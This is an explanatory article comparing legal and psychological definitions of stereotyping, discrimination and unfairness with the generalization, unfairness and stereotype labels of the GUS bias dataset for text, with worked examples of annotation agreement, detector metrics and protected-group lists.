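# Legal and psychological definitions of stereotyping, generalization and unfair treatment in taxonomies of bias for text

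## The terms from law, psychology and text labelling

A taxonomy of bias is a set of defined categories for sorting biased text. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, write these taxonomies to build datasets. People read many sentences and label the biased ones by category. A program then learns from the labelled sentences to find similar ones in, for example, news articles, social media posts or chatbot output.

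Most of the category names are older than the programs. "Stereotype" comes from the social sciences, and "discrimination" has a narrower meaning in law than in psychology. GUS, an October 2024 dataset named after its labels generalization, unfairness and stereotype, is one of several whose vocabulary overlaps with that of psychologists and courts. Readers need a few terms from each field to tell whether such a label means what a psychologist or a lawyer would mean by it.

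### Stereotype, prejudice and discrimination

Social psychologists divide bias against a group into belief, feeling and behaviour. In Noba's teaching module *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, the psychologist Susan Fiske illustrates the division with the example of Margaret, who is 80 and runs half-marathons. Someone who assumes that Margaret is frail because she is old holds a stereotype. Someone who dislikes her because they dislike old people shows prejudice. If her friends leave her out of a holiday because they expect her to move too slowly, they discriminate against her.

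These often occur together, but they don't have to. Portland State University's *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, another version of the module, describes people who react badly to a group without knowing even the most superficial stereotype about it. A person can also believe a stereotype for years and never act on it.

NLP researchers use the same division. In their survey *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) use it to distinguish stereotypes from hate speech, which is usually openly hostile. A stereotype need not be hostile. Their examples include "Women are naturally bad at driving", but also "Asian people are good at math". They also give a medical example in which belief and behaviour do seem to be connected. Some medical staff offer Black patients less pain relief than white patients who report similar pain, and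 they link this to a false belief that Black people feel less pain.

Definitions of a stereotype differ on whether it has to be false. Fiske's module says a stereotype rests on an incorrect belief that the category describes the person, so someone labelling sentences under this definition would first have to check the facts about each group. Cignarella and colleagues define stereotypes without reference to truth, as recurrent, socially constructed associations that give people fixed characteristics because of their group. In the broader sense, a stereotype is any belief that associates members of a social group with particular traits, roles or behaviour.

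In a second example from Noba, a job interviewer with a negative view of women acts distant and withdrawn with a female candidate without realizing it, and she may then perform worse. A psychologist would already call the interviewer's behaviour biased, but a lawyer would first ask what the employer did next and why.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law covers only a small part of the behaviour that psychologists study. It applies to particular settings, such as employment, and to particular grounds, which lawyers call protected characteristics. For example, a person has no legal claim against friends who go on holiday without her.

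In the United States, the central employment statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, now part of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. It forbids employers to refuse to hire people because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. American lawyers call a breach of this rule disparate treatment. The phrase does not appear in the rule, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, uses it for intentional discrimination. An example of disparate treatment is a garage owner rejecting a woman who has the same training as a male applicant because he does not want a woman in the workshop.

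An employer can also break Title VII with a rule that mentions no group. The classic case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971 (text on FindLaw). Until July 1965, Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in the other operating departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests to work in any department except Labor.

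The requirements applied to everyone but affected Black and white people differently. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included both of Duke Power's. The company had not seriously studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted good work, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing the jobs satisfactorily. The Court ruled against the company, although it did not dispute the finding that Duke Power had adopted the requirements without meaning to discriminate. It said the Act prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

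This is disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Complainants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity". Complainants can also win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule of thumb for how large the disparity has to be, which the EEOC issued in 1978. If an employer selects members of a protected group at less than four fifths of the rate for everyone else, a court may take that as initial evidence of adverse impact. A pass rate of 6% against 58% is about one tenth, well below that threshold.

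The current US government wants to narrow disparate impact. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject are unconstitutional because they expose employers to liability for unequal outcomes, whatever the employer's likely intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, but the statute has not changed. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law, and New York recently amended its human rights law to recognize disparate impact expressly. The definition therefore still holds, though federal agencies may enforce it less.

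European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) defines both for sex discrimination at work:

- Direct discrimination means treating a person worse, because of sex, than someone else in a similar position "is, has been or would be treated". The words "would be" matter here, because they allow a comparison with a hypothetical person. The woman at the garage could have a case even if no man had applied.
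- Indirect discrimination means an apparently neutral rule that would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A minimum height for warehouse staff would exclude many more women than men, so the employer would have to show that the work really needs tall people.

Other directives cover race, disability and further grounds, and all define direct discrimination in essentially the same way, according to the law professor Colm O'Cinneide. The American and European terms are close but not interchangeable, because the EEOC equates disparate treatment with intentional discrimination, while the directive's definition of direct discrimination does not mention intention.

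### Representational and allocational harm

NLP researchers also use the terms representational harm and allocational harm, which classify the harm a system does rather than the legal wrong someone commits. Talat and Blodgett (2025) define both in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*. Representational harm comes from the way a system depicts a group, for example by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it. Language models that routinely misgender transgender and non-binary people do this kind of harm. Allocational harm (Talat and Blodgett write "allocative") occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, as in hiring or criminal justice. Their example is content moderation software that disproportionately penalizes posts in African American English, which may exclude their writers from online discussion.

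Besides this pair, Talat and Blodgett list other ways a system can hurt people, including working less well for some groups and the psychological effects that can follow. In an experiment they cite, voice assistants misheard Black users more often than white users, and the Black participants came away more self-conscious and with lower self-esteem. They also describe bias and fairness as contested concepts, with several definitions that sometimes conflict.

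Allocational harm overlaps with discrimination law, since Title VII covers jobs and pay. But an uneven distribution is not necessarily discrimination. Ferrer and colleagues imagine a hiring algorithm that favours young applicants. It is statistically biased, but in their view it discriminates only if nothing about the setting justifies hiring more young people than old. That cannot be determined from the ratio of young to old hires.

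Their article also shows how a legal term can broaden when computing researchers use it. It gives a legal definition of discrimination as unfair or unequal treatment based on characteristics "such as income, education, gender or ethnicity". Income and education are not on Title VII's list of protected characteristics. The broader definition matters little in a survey article, but in instructions for labelling text it would change which sentences receive the label.

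### How text becomes labelled data

To turn text into data, researchers first write the taxonomy and instructions for annotators, who are usually people and sometimes language models. The annotators then read the text and assign labels, which are the categories of the taxonomy. A label applies to a whole sentence in some datasets and to a span, a stretch of words inside the sentence, in others. In the sentence "My uncle thinks women are naturally bad at driving, so he books the taxis," an annotator who works with spans might label only the six words from "women" to "driving" as a stereotype. Span labels carry more information than sentence labels, but they are harder to get right because two annotators can agree that a sentence contains a stereotype and still disagree about where it begins.

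Researchers check the quality of labels by having several annotators label the same text independently and measuring how often they agree. Suppose two annotators read 100 sentences and decide whether each one contains a stereotype. Both say yes to 20 sentences and both say no to 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each saying yes to 10. They therefore agree on 80 of the 100 sentences, but two people who each picked 30 sentences at random would agree on about 58. Researchers often correct for this chance agreement, and one common measure is Cohen's kappa. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which here gives (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.52. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

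Now suppose the annotators discuss their disagreements and settle on 25 sentences that contain a stereotype. A detector, which has learned from other labelled sentences, reads the same 100 and flags 20 of them. Of those flags, 15 are correct (true positives) and 5 are wrong (false positives). The detector has also missed 10 of the 25 stereotypes (false negatives). Researchers usually summarize such a result with three numbers:

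- **Precision** is the share of the detector's flags that are correct: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of the labelled stereotypes that the detector found: 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- **F1** combines the two. It is twice their product divided by their sum: (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

F1 is useful because precision and recall are each easy to inflate on their own. A detector that flagged all 100 sentences would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 25% and its F1 only 0.40. Simple accuracy has a similar weakness, since a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 75 of the 100 sentences but miss all 25 that it should flag.

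With spans, the result also depends on how researchers count matches. If the detector marks only "bad at driving" in the sentence about the uncle, it has found half of the labelled words. It gets partial credit if the researcher counts word by word, but none if the researcher requires the exact span. Two F1 scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted in the same way.

These numbers measure how well the detector agrees with the annotators, not whether the definition behind a label was a good one. If the annotators worked from a poor definition of a stereotype, a detector could reach an F1 of 1 by applying the same definition perfectly.

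### Seven example sentences

Law judges acts, psychology studies beliefs, and a text classifier sees words. The differences are easiest to follow on short sentences such as these:

1. "Women are gossips."
2. "On average, women live longer than men."
3. "She was refused promotion because she had a child."
4. "We want a young man for this job."
5. "She should dress more femininely if she wants promotion."
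6. "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him."
7. "You are an idiot."

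## The legal and psychological sources behind the generalization, unfairness and stereotype labels

The sentence "Women are gossips" comes from the GUS project. In *Responsible AI in NLP*, Powers, Raza and colleagues (2024) describe getting it by asking a language model for a negative statement about women that contained a stereotype. They labeled "Women" a generalization, "gossips" unfair, and the whole phrase a stereotype.

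The paper first appeared in October 2024 and was revised in February and September 2025. The first two versions justify the choice of categories by saying they are common in "legal and psychological literature", citing four works, one by a legal philosopher and three by psychologists who study the workplace. Readers could reasonably infer that a word labelled "unfair" has something to do with what courts or personnel psychologists call unfair. The February version also describes the work as particularly relevant for "regulatory and compliance frameworks", so a compliance officer might take a flag for unfairness as a sign of legal trouble.

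### The three working definitions

Powers and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, propose labels, which people then reviewed. The model's instructions contained one definition for each label. In the September 2025 version, they read:

- **Generalizations:** "Any broad generalization of a group or ubiquitous classifiers, including adjectives and descriptors."
- **Unfairness:** "Any harsh or unjust characterization or offensive language."
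- **Stereotypes:** "Any multi-word statement that contains a stereotype targeting a group, explicit or implicit."

The first and third definitions are circular, so an annotator who does not already know what a stereotype is cannot learn it from them. "Ubiquitous classifiers" is also unclear. It may refer to words such as "all" and "always", which the project's codebook requires annotators to include in a span when those words help make the biased claim.

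The definition of unfairness is loose, though not circular. Its parts are joined by "or", so a harsh description, an unjust description or offensive language is enough on its own. A description can be harsh without being unjust, as when a referee accurately calls an accountant dishonest. This is the only one of the three definitions that does not mention a group. Read literally, it covers "You are an idiot", although the codebook separately defines the groups that count as targets.

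The introduction to the September version gives a second set of descriptions. Stereotypes assign attributes to a group, unfairness attaches "unfair or pejorative descriptors", and generalizations make "categorical or quantificational claims about groups". These are clearer, but they don't quite match the labelled example. The word "women" makes no claim without the rest of the sentence, and the whole sentence already has the stereotype label.

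In this example, the labels follow the grammar of the sentence. One marks the group, one marks the insult, and one marks the statement that joins them. The February version refers to "parts of speech such as generalizations, unfairness, or stereotypes". They aren't parts of speech in the usual sense, but the phrase fairly describes how the labels work here. This division would be surprising in law or psychology, where nobody needs to decide which word of a sentence is biased.

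### What makes discrimination wrong

The legal philosopher among the four is Larry Alexander of the University of San Diego. Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, asks a moral question about people who treat others differently. The subtitle lists the four things he examines: biases, preferences, stereotypes and proxies. An employer who turns down every woman who applies for a warehouse job could have any of them as a motive:

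- **Bias.** He thinks women matter less than men.
- **Preference.** He thinks women matter just as much, but he likes working with men.
- **Stereotype.** He wrongly believes that hardly any women can lift the crates.
- **Proxy.** He knows that men are stronger on average, and he uses sex as a cheap substitute for a strength test.

Alexander (1992) argues that bias is wrong in itself because it rests on a false and disrespectful belief about the moral status of other people. Acting on that belief wrongs them even if little else happens to them. An employer can have the other three motives while accepting that applicants are his moral equals. Whether acting on those motives is wrong depends largely on the consequences, such as whether many employers do the same and women cannot find work. A stereotype also predicts badly, so the employer loses good workers too.

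Alexander's scheme has four categories, and only one of them, stereotypes, shares its name with a GUS label. Generalization has no category of its own, although stereotypes and proxies both involve generalizing about a group. In Alexander's scheme, it matters whether the generalization is accurate and what the employer uses it for. The GUS definition of a generalization includes neither factor.

His categories would also be hard for an annotator to apply to text, because the same sentence can fit all four motives. An employer who writes "We want a young man for this job", the fourth example sentence, may despise women and older people, enjoy the company of young men, have wrong ideas about who can do the work, or be relying on accurate averages.

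In *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?*, Alexander (2016) reviewed philosophers' explanations of why discrimination is wrong, including his own earlier one, and found none of them persuasive. If discrimination is wrongful, he concluded, "we still don't know why it is". This conclusion concerns moral explanations and doesn't change the law, so an American employer who refuses to hire women still breaks Title VII. But someone who cites the 1992 article as authority for what makes a statement unfair is relying on an account that Alexander had rejected eight years before GUS came out.

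The article has nonetheless been influential. The philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen says it largely shaped his work on private discrimination, meaning discrimination by individuals and organizations outside government. He considers whether people might have a right to discriminate in ways that are morally wrong. The question only makes sense if "wrong" and "unlawful" differ, and users can't tell from the name "unfairness" which of the two the label is about.

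Deborah Hellman starts from something closer to text, the meaning that a discriminatory act expresses. On her view, the act is wrong if it demeans people by conveying that they are unworthy of equal concern, whatever the person who does it privately believes. An annotator has a better chance of judging this from a sentence, since it concerns public meaning. The GUS codebook has a similar rule for implicit bias, under which annotators include cases where "a reasonable reader can infer group targeting". Hellman would have been a more natural source for these labels than Alexander.

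### Unfair discrimination in job interviews

The second work is Richard Arvey's 1979 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, "Unfair discrimination in the employment interview". Its subtitle, "Legal and psychological aspects", is the closest of the four titles to the phrase in the GUS paper. The review covers court cases and psychological research on whether interviewers judge applicants differently because of race, sex, age or disability.

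Later personnel psychologists cite the review to argue that unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask each applicant whatever comes to mind, are hard to defend in court because the judgments are subjective and applicants do not all face the same questions. They propose asking everyone the same job-related questions and scoring the answers in the same way. This remedy applies whether or not the interviewer uses harsh language.

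In Arvey's field, "unfair discrimination" had a technical meaning. The psychologist Robert Guion gave a widely used definition in 1966, which says that it exists when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to be hired for it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and 60 people in each group would do the job well. If the company hires 30 of the men and 15 of the women, the selection is unfair by this definition, because the women were as likely to succeed as the men but half as likely to be hired.

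Now suppose that 60 of the men but only 30 of the women would have done the job well. The company again hires 30 men and 15 women. The difference in hiring now matches the difference in their chances of doing the job well, so it does not by itself show unfairness in Guion's sense. A lawyer might still question it, because women were hired at half the rate of men, well below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The employer might then have to show that whatever produced the gap was job related. The "legal and psychological literature" therefore contains more than one test of unfairness.

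Both tests need facts about a decision, such as who applied, who was hired and what the job required. The GUS definition of unfairness needs none of these and keeps little of the concept beyond the word "unfair". GUS would be more likely to flag the words of an interviewer who insults all the applicants but hires the right people than those of one who is polite to every woman he meets but discriminates against them all.

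### Gender stereotypes at work

Madeline Heilman's 2012 review "Gender stereotypes and workplace bias" comes closest to supporting one of the labels. It belongs to a line of work in which she distinguishes descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what women and men are like, from prescriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what they should be like. In a 2001 article, she notes that the content of the two overlaps a great deal. For example, many people believe that women are caring and also that they ought to be.

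Heilman and Parks-Stamm (2007) explain in *Gender stereotypes in the workplace* that the two kinds of stereotype hold women back in different ways. They use Heilman's lack of fit model for descriptive stereotypes. People have ideas about what women are like and what a job requires. If men have traditionally held the job, its perceived requirements tend to include traits, such as assertiveness, that people don't associate with women. Evaluators see a poor match and expect a woman to do badly, which affects how they judge her.

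Prescriptive stereotypes set norms for how women should behave, and a woman who breaks them meets disapproval and social penalties even when nobody doubts that she can do the work. A manager who thinks women should be modest may accept that a saleswoman is his best negotiator and still judge her difficult. A woman can therefore be penalized for seeming unable to do a job, or for doing it in a way that people think unsuitable for a woman.

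Better information about someone does not necessarily remove the descriptive stereotype. Heilman describes research in which people attributed different traits to men and women even when they knew that both were managers. The difference shrank only when the researchers presented the women as highly successful.

Stereotypes are the one part of the literature that fits easily into a text label, because people can put them into words. "Women are gossips" expresses a descriptive stereotype, and "She should dress more femininely if she wants promotion" expresses a prescriptive one. The GUS definition can cover both but does not separate them. The dataset includes positive as well as negative statements about groups. This is consistent with the lack of fit model, in which even a flattering belief can do harm. The belief that women are caring may help a woman who applies for a nursing job and hurt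 her when she applies to run a trading desk.

That example also shows that the label leaves out the job and the person making the evaluation. For Heilman, the harm comes from the combination of these two with the belief, but an annotator usually has information only about the belief.

The GUS paper has one example that follows the lack-of-fit model well. The introduction to the September version includes a sentence praising a female chief executive for balancing work and family, which "some described as surprising". Powers and colleagues point out that the surprise presupposes that people do not expect a woman leader to succeed. The sentence expresses lack of fit as a compliment, but the paper needs a paragraph to explain this, and its one-line definition of a stereotype gives an annotator little help in finding it.

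### From the laboratory to real personnel decisions

Landy, the last of the four authors, reviewed research on stereotyping and research that used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly people pair social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". People had used both to argue that women and minorities are victims of biased personnel decisions. His 2008 article, *Stereotypes, Bias, and Personnel Decisions*, concluded that the designs of these studies were so far removed from real work settings that they were "largely useless" for drawing inferences about most forms of employment discrimination.

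Landy mainly criticized what he called "stranger to stranger" research, in which college students typically play managers and rate hypothetical employees. According to Wiley's *Stereotypes, bias and personnel decisions* (2008), a summary from the journal's publisher, he conceded that stereotypes might play a role when one stranger evaluates another. But a manager who decides on a promotion, a pay rise or a dismissal usually knows the employee and has seen their work, so Landy thought the experiments were a poor guide to such decisions. He wrote from a litigation support firm that bore his name, so he had a professional interest in what courts accept as evidence, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

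The journal printed 13 commentaries alongside the article, including Heilman and Eagly's *Gender Stereotypes Are Alive, Well, and Busy Producing Workplace Discrimination* (2008). According to Wiley's summary, they objected that experiments with students are only part of the evidence, since researchers have also studied discrimination in natural settings. They also pointed to evidence that stereotypes continue to affect decisions about people whom the decision maker knows. And they argued that if a theory has been well tested and specifies when discrimination becomes more or less likely, researchers can use it to draw conclusions about workplaces they have not studied directly. They cite, among other works, Goldin and Rouse's study of "blind" orchestra auditions, in which a screen hides the musician from the jury, and a study of the evaluations and promotions of senior managers.

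Another reply, by Leslie, King and colleagues (2008), emphasized audit studies. In these, researchers apply for real job openings with invented résumés, or send people to pose as applicants. They vary the applicant's race or sex and keep the qualifications the same. The employers believe they are making a real decision, so any difference in their responses is hard to attribute to an artificial setting.

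Audit studies are a strong answer to Landy on hiring. They are weaker on promotion and dismissal, because the applicants are strangers to the employer. Evidence about people who already work together is more relevant to those decisions, and Heilman and Eagly were right to include it.

Some evidence also supports Landy's doubts. Across 21 studies of age discrimination in job interviews, laboratory experiments that did not assess other job-relevant characteristics commonly found discrimination, while the five field studies found far less. Anthony Greenwald, a co-creator of the IAT, granted in the title of his commentary that accountability and knowledge of the individual can moderate stereotyping. Landy did not think the replies had settled much, and he titled his response "I Guess We Will Just Have to Agree to Disagree".

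Landy is an odd source for a set of bias categories because he questioned whether researchers can infer unfair personnel decisions from stereotypes. A text label provides even less information than the experiments he criticized, in which students at least made a decision about someone by rating an invented employee. An annotator who reads "Women are gossips" sees no decision and does not know whether the speaker will ever evaluate a woman's work. The sentence may still merit a label, since a stereotype can be harmful as a depiction, but neither side in this debate would treat it alone as proof of employment discrimination.

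### Where the three categories came from

None of the four works supplies the GUS taxonomy. The table compares what each author examines with what the labels retain.

| Source | What the author examines | Test the author applies | What GUS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Motives for treating people differently | Does the motive deny equal moral worth, or do its consequences make it wrong? | The word "stereotype" |
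| Arvey | Interviewers' judgments of applicants | Would the selection stand up legally and scientifically? | The word "unfair" |
| Heilman | Beliefs about women and men, and their effects at work | Do the beliefs distort evaluations or lead to penalties? | The beliefs, without their effects |
| Landy | Research on stereotypes and implicit associations | Do the findings apply to real personnel decisions? | The word "stereotype" |

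The claim that the categories are common in law and psychology is true only in the sense that lawyers and psychologists write about stereotypes, unfairness and generalizations. They don't treat these as three parallel types of biased language, and a personnel psychologist would not recognize "harsh or unjust characterization or offensive language" as a definition of unfair discrimination.

Powers and colleagues later changed their explanation of the GUS categories. In the September 2025 version, they write that the categories "are informed by sociolinguistic theory and prior bias scholarship". They cite one work there, which they elsewhere describe as a survey calling for fairer evaluation of language models. None of the four earlier sources supports the new sentence. Sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, is a more plausible origin for labels that apply to words, but Powers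 and colleagues do not say which sociolinguistic theory they mean or how three categories follow from it.

The September version still uses some legal vocabulary. The authors credit surveys with drawing attention to "disparate impacts across demographic groups". In context, this seems to mean that a system affects groups differently, which is only part of the legal meaning.

The three categories stayed the same while the explanation for them changed, which suggests that the labels never depended much on the sources. The dataset's documentation suggests a simpler origin in the prompts used to generate its sentences. According to Ethical Spectacle Research's *GUS Dataset* (2024), the project generated about 37,500 biased sentences with a language model and labelled a random sample of 3,739. Each prompt specified a type of statement, such as "stereotypes", "false assumptions", "offensive language"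 or "unfair generalizations". These everyday descriptions of biased speech are much closer to the working definitions than anything in Alexander or Arvey. The page gives no legal or psychological source for them.

The labels may still be useful for finding insulting descriptions of groups in a large collection of text. The problem arises when users take the citations as evidence that a detector recognizes unfairness in a legal or psychological sense.

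### How to trace a label to its source

Anyone who builds or buys a bias detector can check its labels in the same way. The check mostly takes patience, because definitions tend to be spread across several documents.

1. **Collect every definition of the label.** Look at each version of the paper, the annotators' codebook, the prompts and the dataset page, and copy out the exact words. They may disagree. Ethical Spectacle Research, for example, describes the field that should hold the three GUS labels as a marker for "racial bias", which looks like a copying error.

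2. **Find the sentence that credits a source, then read the source.** A title is not enough. "Unfair discrimination" in Arvey's title refers to how interviewers select applicants, and nobody could guess from Landy's title that he doubts much of the research on his subject.

3. **Identify the object.** Decide whether the source is about an act, a belief or an utterance. A text label always applies to an utterance, so if the source is about something else, work out what connects the two. A sentence can express a belief fairly directly. It can also report an act, but then the annotator has to take the speaker's word for what happened.

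4. **Write down the source's test of wrongness and the facts it requires.** Tests of discrimination usually require a comparison. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* illustrates this with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case on racially segregated schools. The right comparison for Black citizens of Kansas was with white citizens, typically of the same society. It would have been a mistake to deny that they faced discrimination on the grounds that Black people in South Africa were treated no better. If a label's definition has no place for a comparison, it cannot be applying a test of this kind.

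5. **Apply both definitions to the same sentences.** "She was refused promotion because she had a child" describes something that a personnel psychologist might well call unfair, after checking how the employer treated equally promising colleagues without children. It contains no harsh or offensive words, so an annotator following the GUS definition could easily leave it without an unfairness label. "You are an idiot" gives the opposite result, since it is offensive but involves no selection decision. Even a handful of sentences like these can reveal a difference that is easy to miss when comparing definitions in the abstract.

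6. **Decide whether to keep the name and the citation.** If the label preserves both the object and the test, keep them. If it preserves part of the concept, say which part. A stereotype label could cite Heilman for the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive beliefs, with a note that it does not measure their effects on anyone's career. If only the word is left, a plainer name is better. "Derogatory description" would give users of GUS a more accurate idea of what the unfairness label finds, and it would not need a citation to employment research.

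## Choosing which groups the labels cover

"Accountants are dull" is a stereotype in the broad sense, but whether it belongs in a dataset depends on which groups the dataset covers. Most taxonomies define these groups with a list of categories such as race, religion and age, and several of these lists come at least partly from employment law.

The three GUS labels do not name the kind of group that a sentence targets. But Powers and colleagues used a list of eleven domains to build the prompts that generated their sentences, so the list still shaped which groups the detector learned about. Occupation is not one of the domains, so the detector may not handle accountants as well as it handles women or Muslims.

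### From protected characteristics to bias categories

The usual starting point is the list of protected characteristics in US federal employment law. The EEOC's *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* lists race, color, religion, sex (including pregnancy, sexual orientation and transgender status), national origin, age (40 or older), disability and genetic information.

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) adapted this list for *CrowS-Pairs*, a dataset for measuring stereotypes in language models. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" is paired with the same claim about people who live in mansions. The researchers count how often a model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence. An unbiased model should do so in half of the pairs.

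The 1,508 pairs fall into nine categories: race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. Nangia and colleagues call the categories "a narrowed version" of the EEOC's list, which is only partly accurate. They left out genetic information, but they added physical appearance and socioeconomic status and replaced national origin with nationality. An American citizen born in Mexico, for example, has American nationality but Mexican national origin.

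Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the same nine categories in *BBQ*, which tests how models answer questions. In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a math class, and the model has to say who is bad at math. The text doesn't include this information, so the correct answer is that it is unknown. Parrish and colleagues describe their categories as "mostly taken" from the EEOC's, but say they broadened physical appearance to include features such as weight. The stereotypes within the categories came from elsewhere, and each needed supporting evidence, which could be a research article, a news report, a Wikipedia page or a personal blog.

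The Chinese benchmark *McBE*, by Lan, Su and colleagues (2025), bases some of its twelve categories, such as gender, health and socioeconomic status, on groups that Chinese labour and disability laws protect. Lan and colleagues added others that those laws do not explicitly cover, including sexual minorities and fans of subcultures, after looking at news, forums and social media. They argue that lists made for English-speaking countries do not fully fit other cultures. Their own list still has a close equivalent for all nine CrowS-Pairs categories, if health stands in for disability, and adds region, worldview and subculture.

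The eleven GUS domains are the nine CrowS-Pairs categories plus education and politics. Powers and colleagues give no legal source for them. They cite CrowS-Pairs elsewhere but don't say they borrowed its categories, and the nine are familiar enough that the researchers may have chosen them independently.

A benchmark can list a category but include little data for it. CrowS-Pairs has 516 pairs about race and only 60 about disability, although workers earned a bonus for writing about four different categories. Race therefore counts for about a third of a model's overall score, while a single pair can change the disability score by almost two percentage points. Parrish and colleagues avoided some of this imbalance by writing at least 25 templates for every category.

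### The GUS domains beside federal employment law

The table compares the GUS domains with the federal laws that the EEOC enforces. State laws can protect more people.

| GUS domain | Some of the groups listed | Covered by the laws the EEOC enforces? |
|---|---|---|
| Racial | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Indigenous people | Yes |
| Religious | Christians, Muslims, Hindus, atheists | Yes |
| Gender | Women, men, non-binary people | Yes, under sex, though the EEOC's list does not name non-binary people |
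| Sexuality | Gay, straight, bisexual and asexual people | Yes, under sex |
| Disability | Wheelchair users, people with cognitive disabilities | Yes |
| Age | Children, teenagers, middle-aged people, older people | Partly: only from age 40 |
| Nationality | Immigrants, refugees, people from Western countries | Partly: national origin is a ground, but immigration status is not |
| Physical | Tall, short, fat, thin and attractive people | Mostly not |
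| Socioeconomic | Poor, working-class and rich people | No |
| Educational | Highly educated people, people with limited formal education | No |
| Political | Republicans, Democrats, conservatives, progressives | No |

A label for age bias can mislead because it may only partly match the groups the law protects. The GUS paper includes "All teenagers are lazy" among its labelled examples. A manager who believed this and refused to hire a 19-year-old would not break the federal age law. According to the EEOC's *Age Discrimination*, that law protects only people aged 40 or over, although some states also protect younger workers.

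Nationality is a partial match for a different reason. According to an EEOC poster, workers are protected "regardless of your immigration status", but only against discrimination on the listed grounds. An employer who turns away a Nigerian refugee because she is Nigerian is discriminating by national origin, which is a listed ground. If he turns her away because he dislikes refugees from anywhere, it is much less clear that a listed ground applies.

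A rule about an uncovered trait, like those in the bottom rows, can still have an unlawful disparate impact, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did and a minimum height might. But in these cases the law protects people because of their race or sex, not because they are short or lack a diploma.

The law also covers genetic information, which includes family medical history, but none of the four datasets has a category for it, probably because few people hold stereotypes about the carriers of a particular gene. An employer might still reject someone whose mother had Huntington's disease, and the law has to deal with that even if nobody says or writes anything insulting.

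### Covering every group or only disadvantaged ones

Anyone designing a taxonomy that includes race has to decide whether it covers stereotypes about white people. GUS covers them, and its domains also list rich people alongside poor people and straight people alongside gay people. CrowS-Pairs covers only stereotypes about groups that have historically been disadvantaged in the United States, and uses advantaged groups for comparison. Its sentence about alcoholics in mansions is a control, but an annotator following the GUS definitions could reasonably label it a stereotype about the rich.

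Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* in June 2025. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the agency that runs Ohio's juvenile prisons. In 2019 she applied for a management job, which went to a lesbian woman. The agency then demoted Ames and gave her old post to a gay man. She sued, claiming that the agency made both decisions because of her sexual orientation. The appeals court applied a rule that plaintiffs from a majority group must also show "background circumstances", meaning evidence that their employer is unusual in discriminating against the majority.

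The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in the opinion, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *CIVIL RIGHTS*, that Title VII protects "any individual" and does not distinguish between majority and minority plaintiffs. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Ohio had discriminated against Ames. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* describes the ruling as confirming the Court's long-standing position, so a taxonomy meant to follow Title VII should have treated majority and minority groups alike even before 2025.

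Other parts of US law protect only one side of a category, however. The age law allows an employer to favour older workers over younger ones, even when both are over 40. Workplace Fairness' *Age Discrimination* describes the leading case, *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), in which a company and its union limited a retirement health benefit to employees who were at least 50. Workers in their forties sued and lost. Disability law is similar. According to Fair360, the EEOC wrote in a letter that nothing in the Americans with Disabilities Act stops an employer from hiring only disabled people. "Following the law" therefore doesn't settle the question for every category.

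The argument for limiting coverage to disadvantaged groups is that stereotypes about them do more harm. Nangia and colleagues argue that these stereotypes spread false beliefs about people who are already disadvantaged and "entrenches inequalities". Rich people, by contrast, are unlikely to lose a flat or a job because of a joke about their drinking. Parrish and colleagues adopt a definition under which representational harm occurs when a system reinforces "the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". If a dataset is meant to measure that harm, stereotypes about dominant groups are mostly outside its scope. Limiting coverage also lets researchers spend a small annotation budget on the stereotypes they expect to do the most harm.

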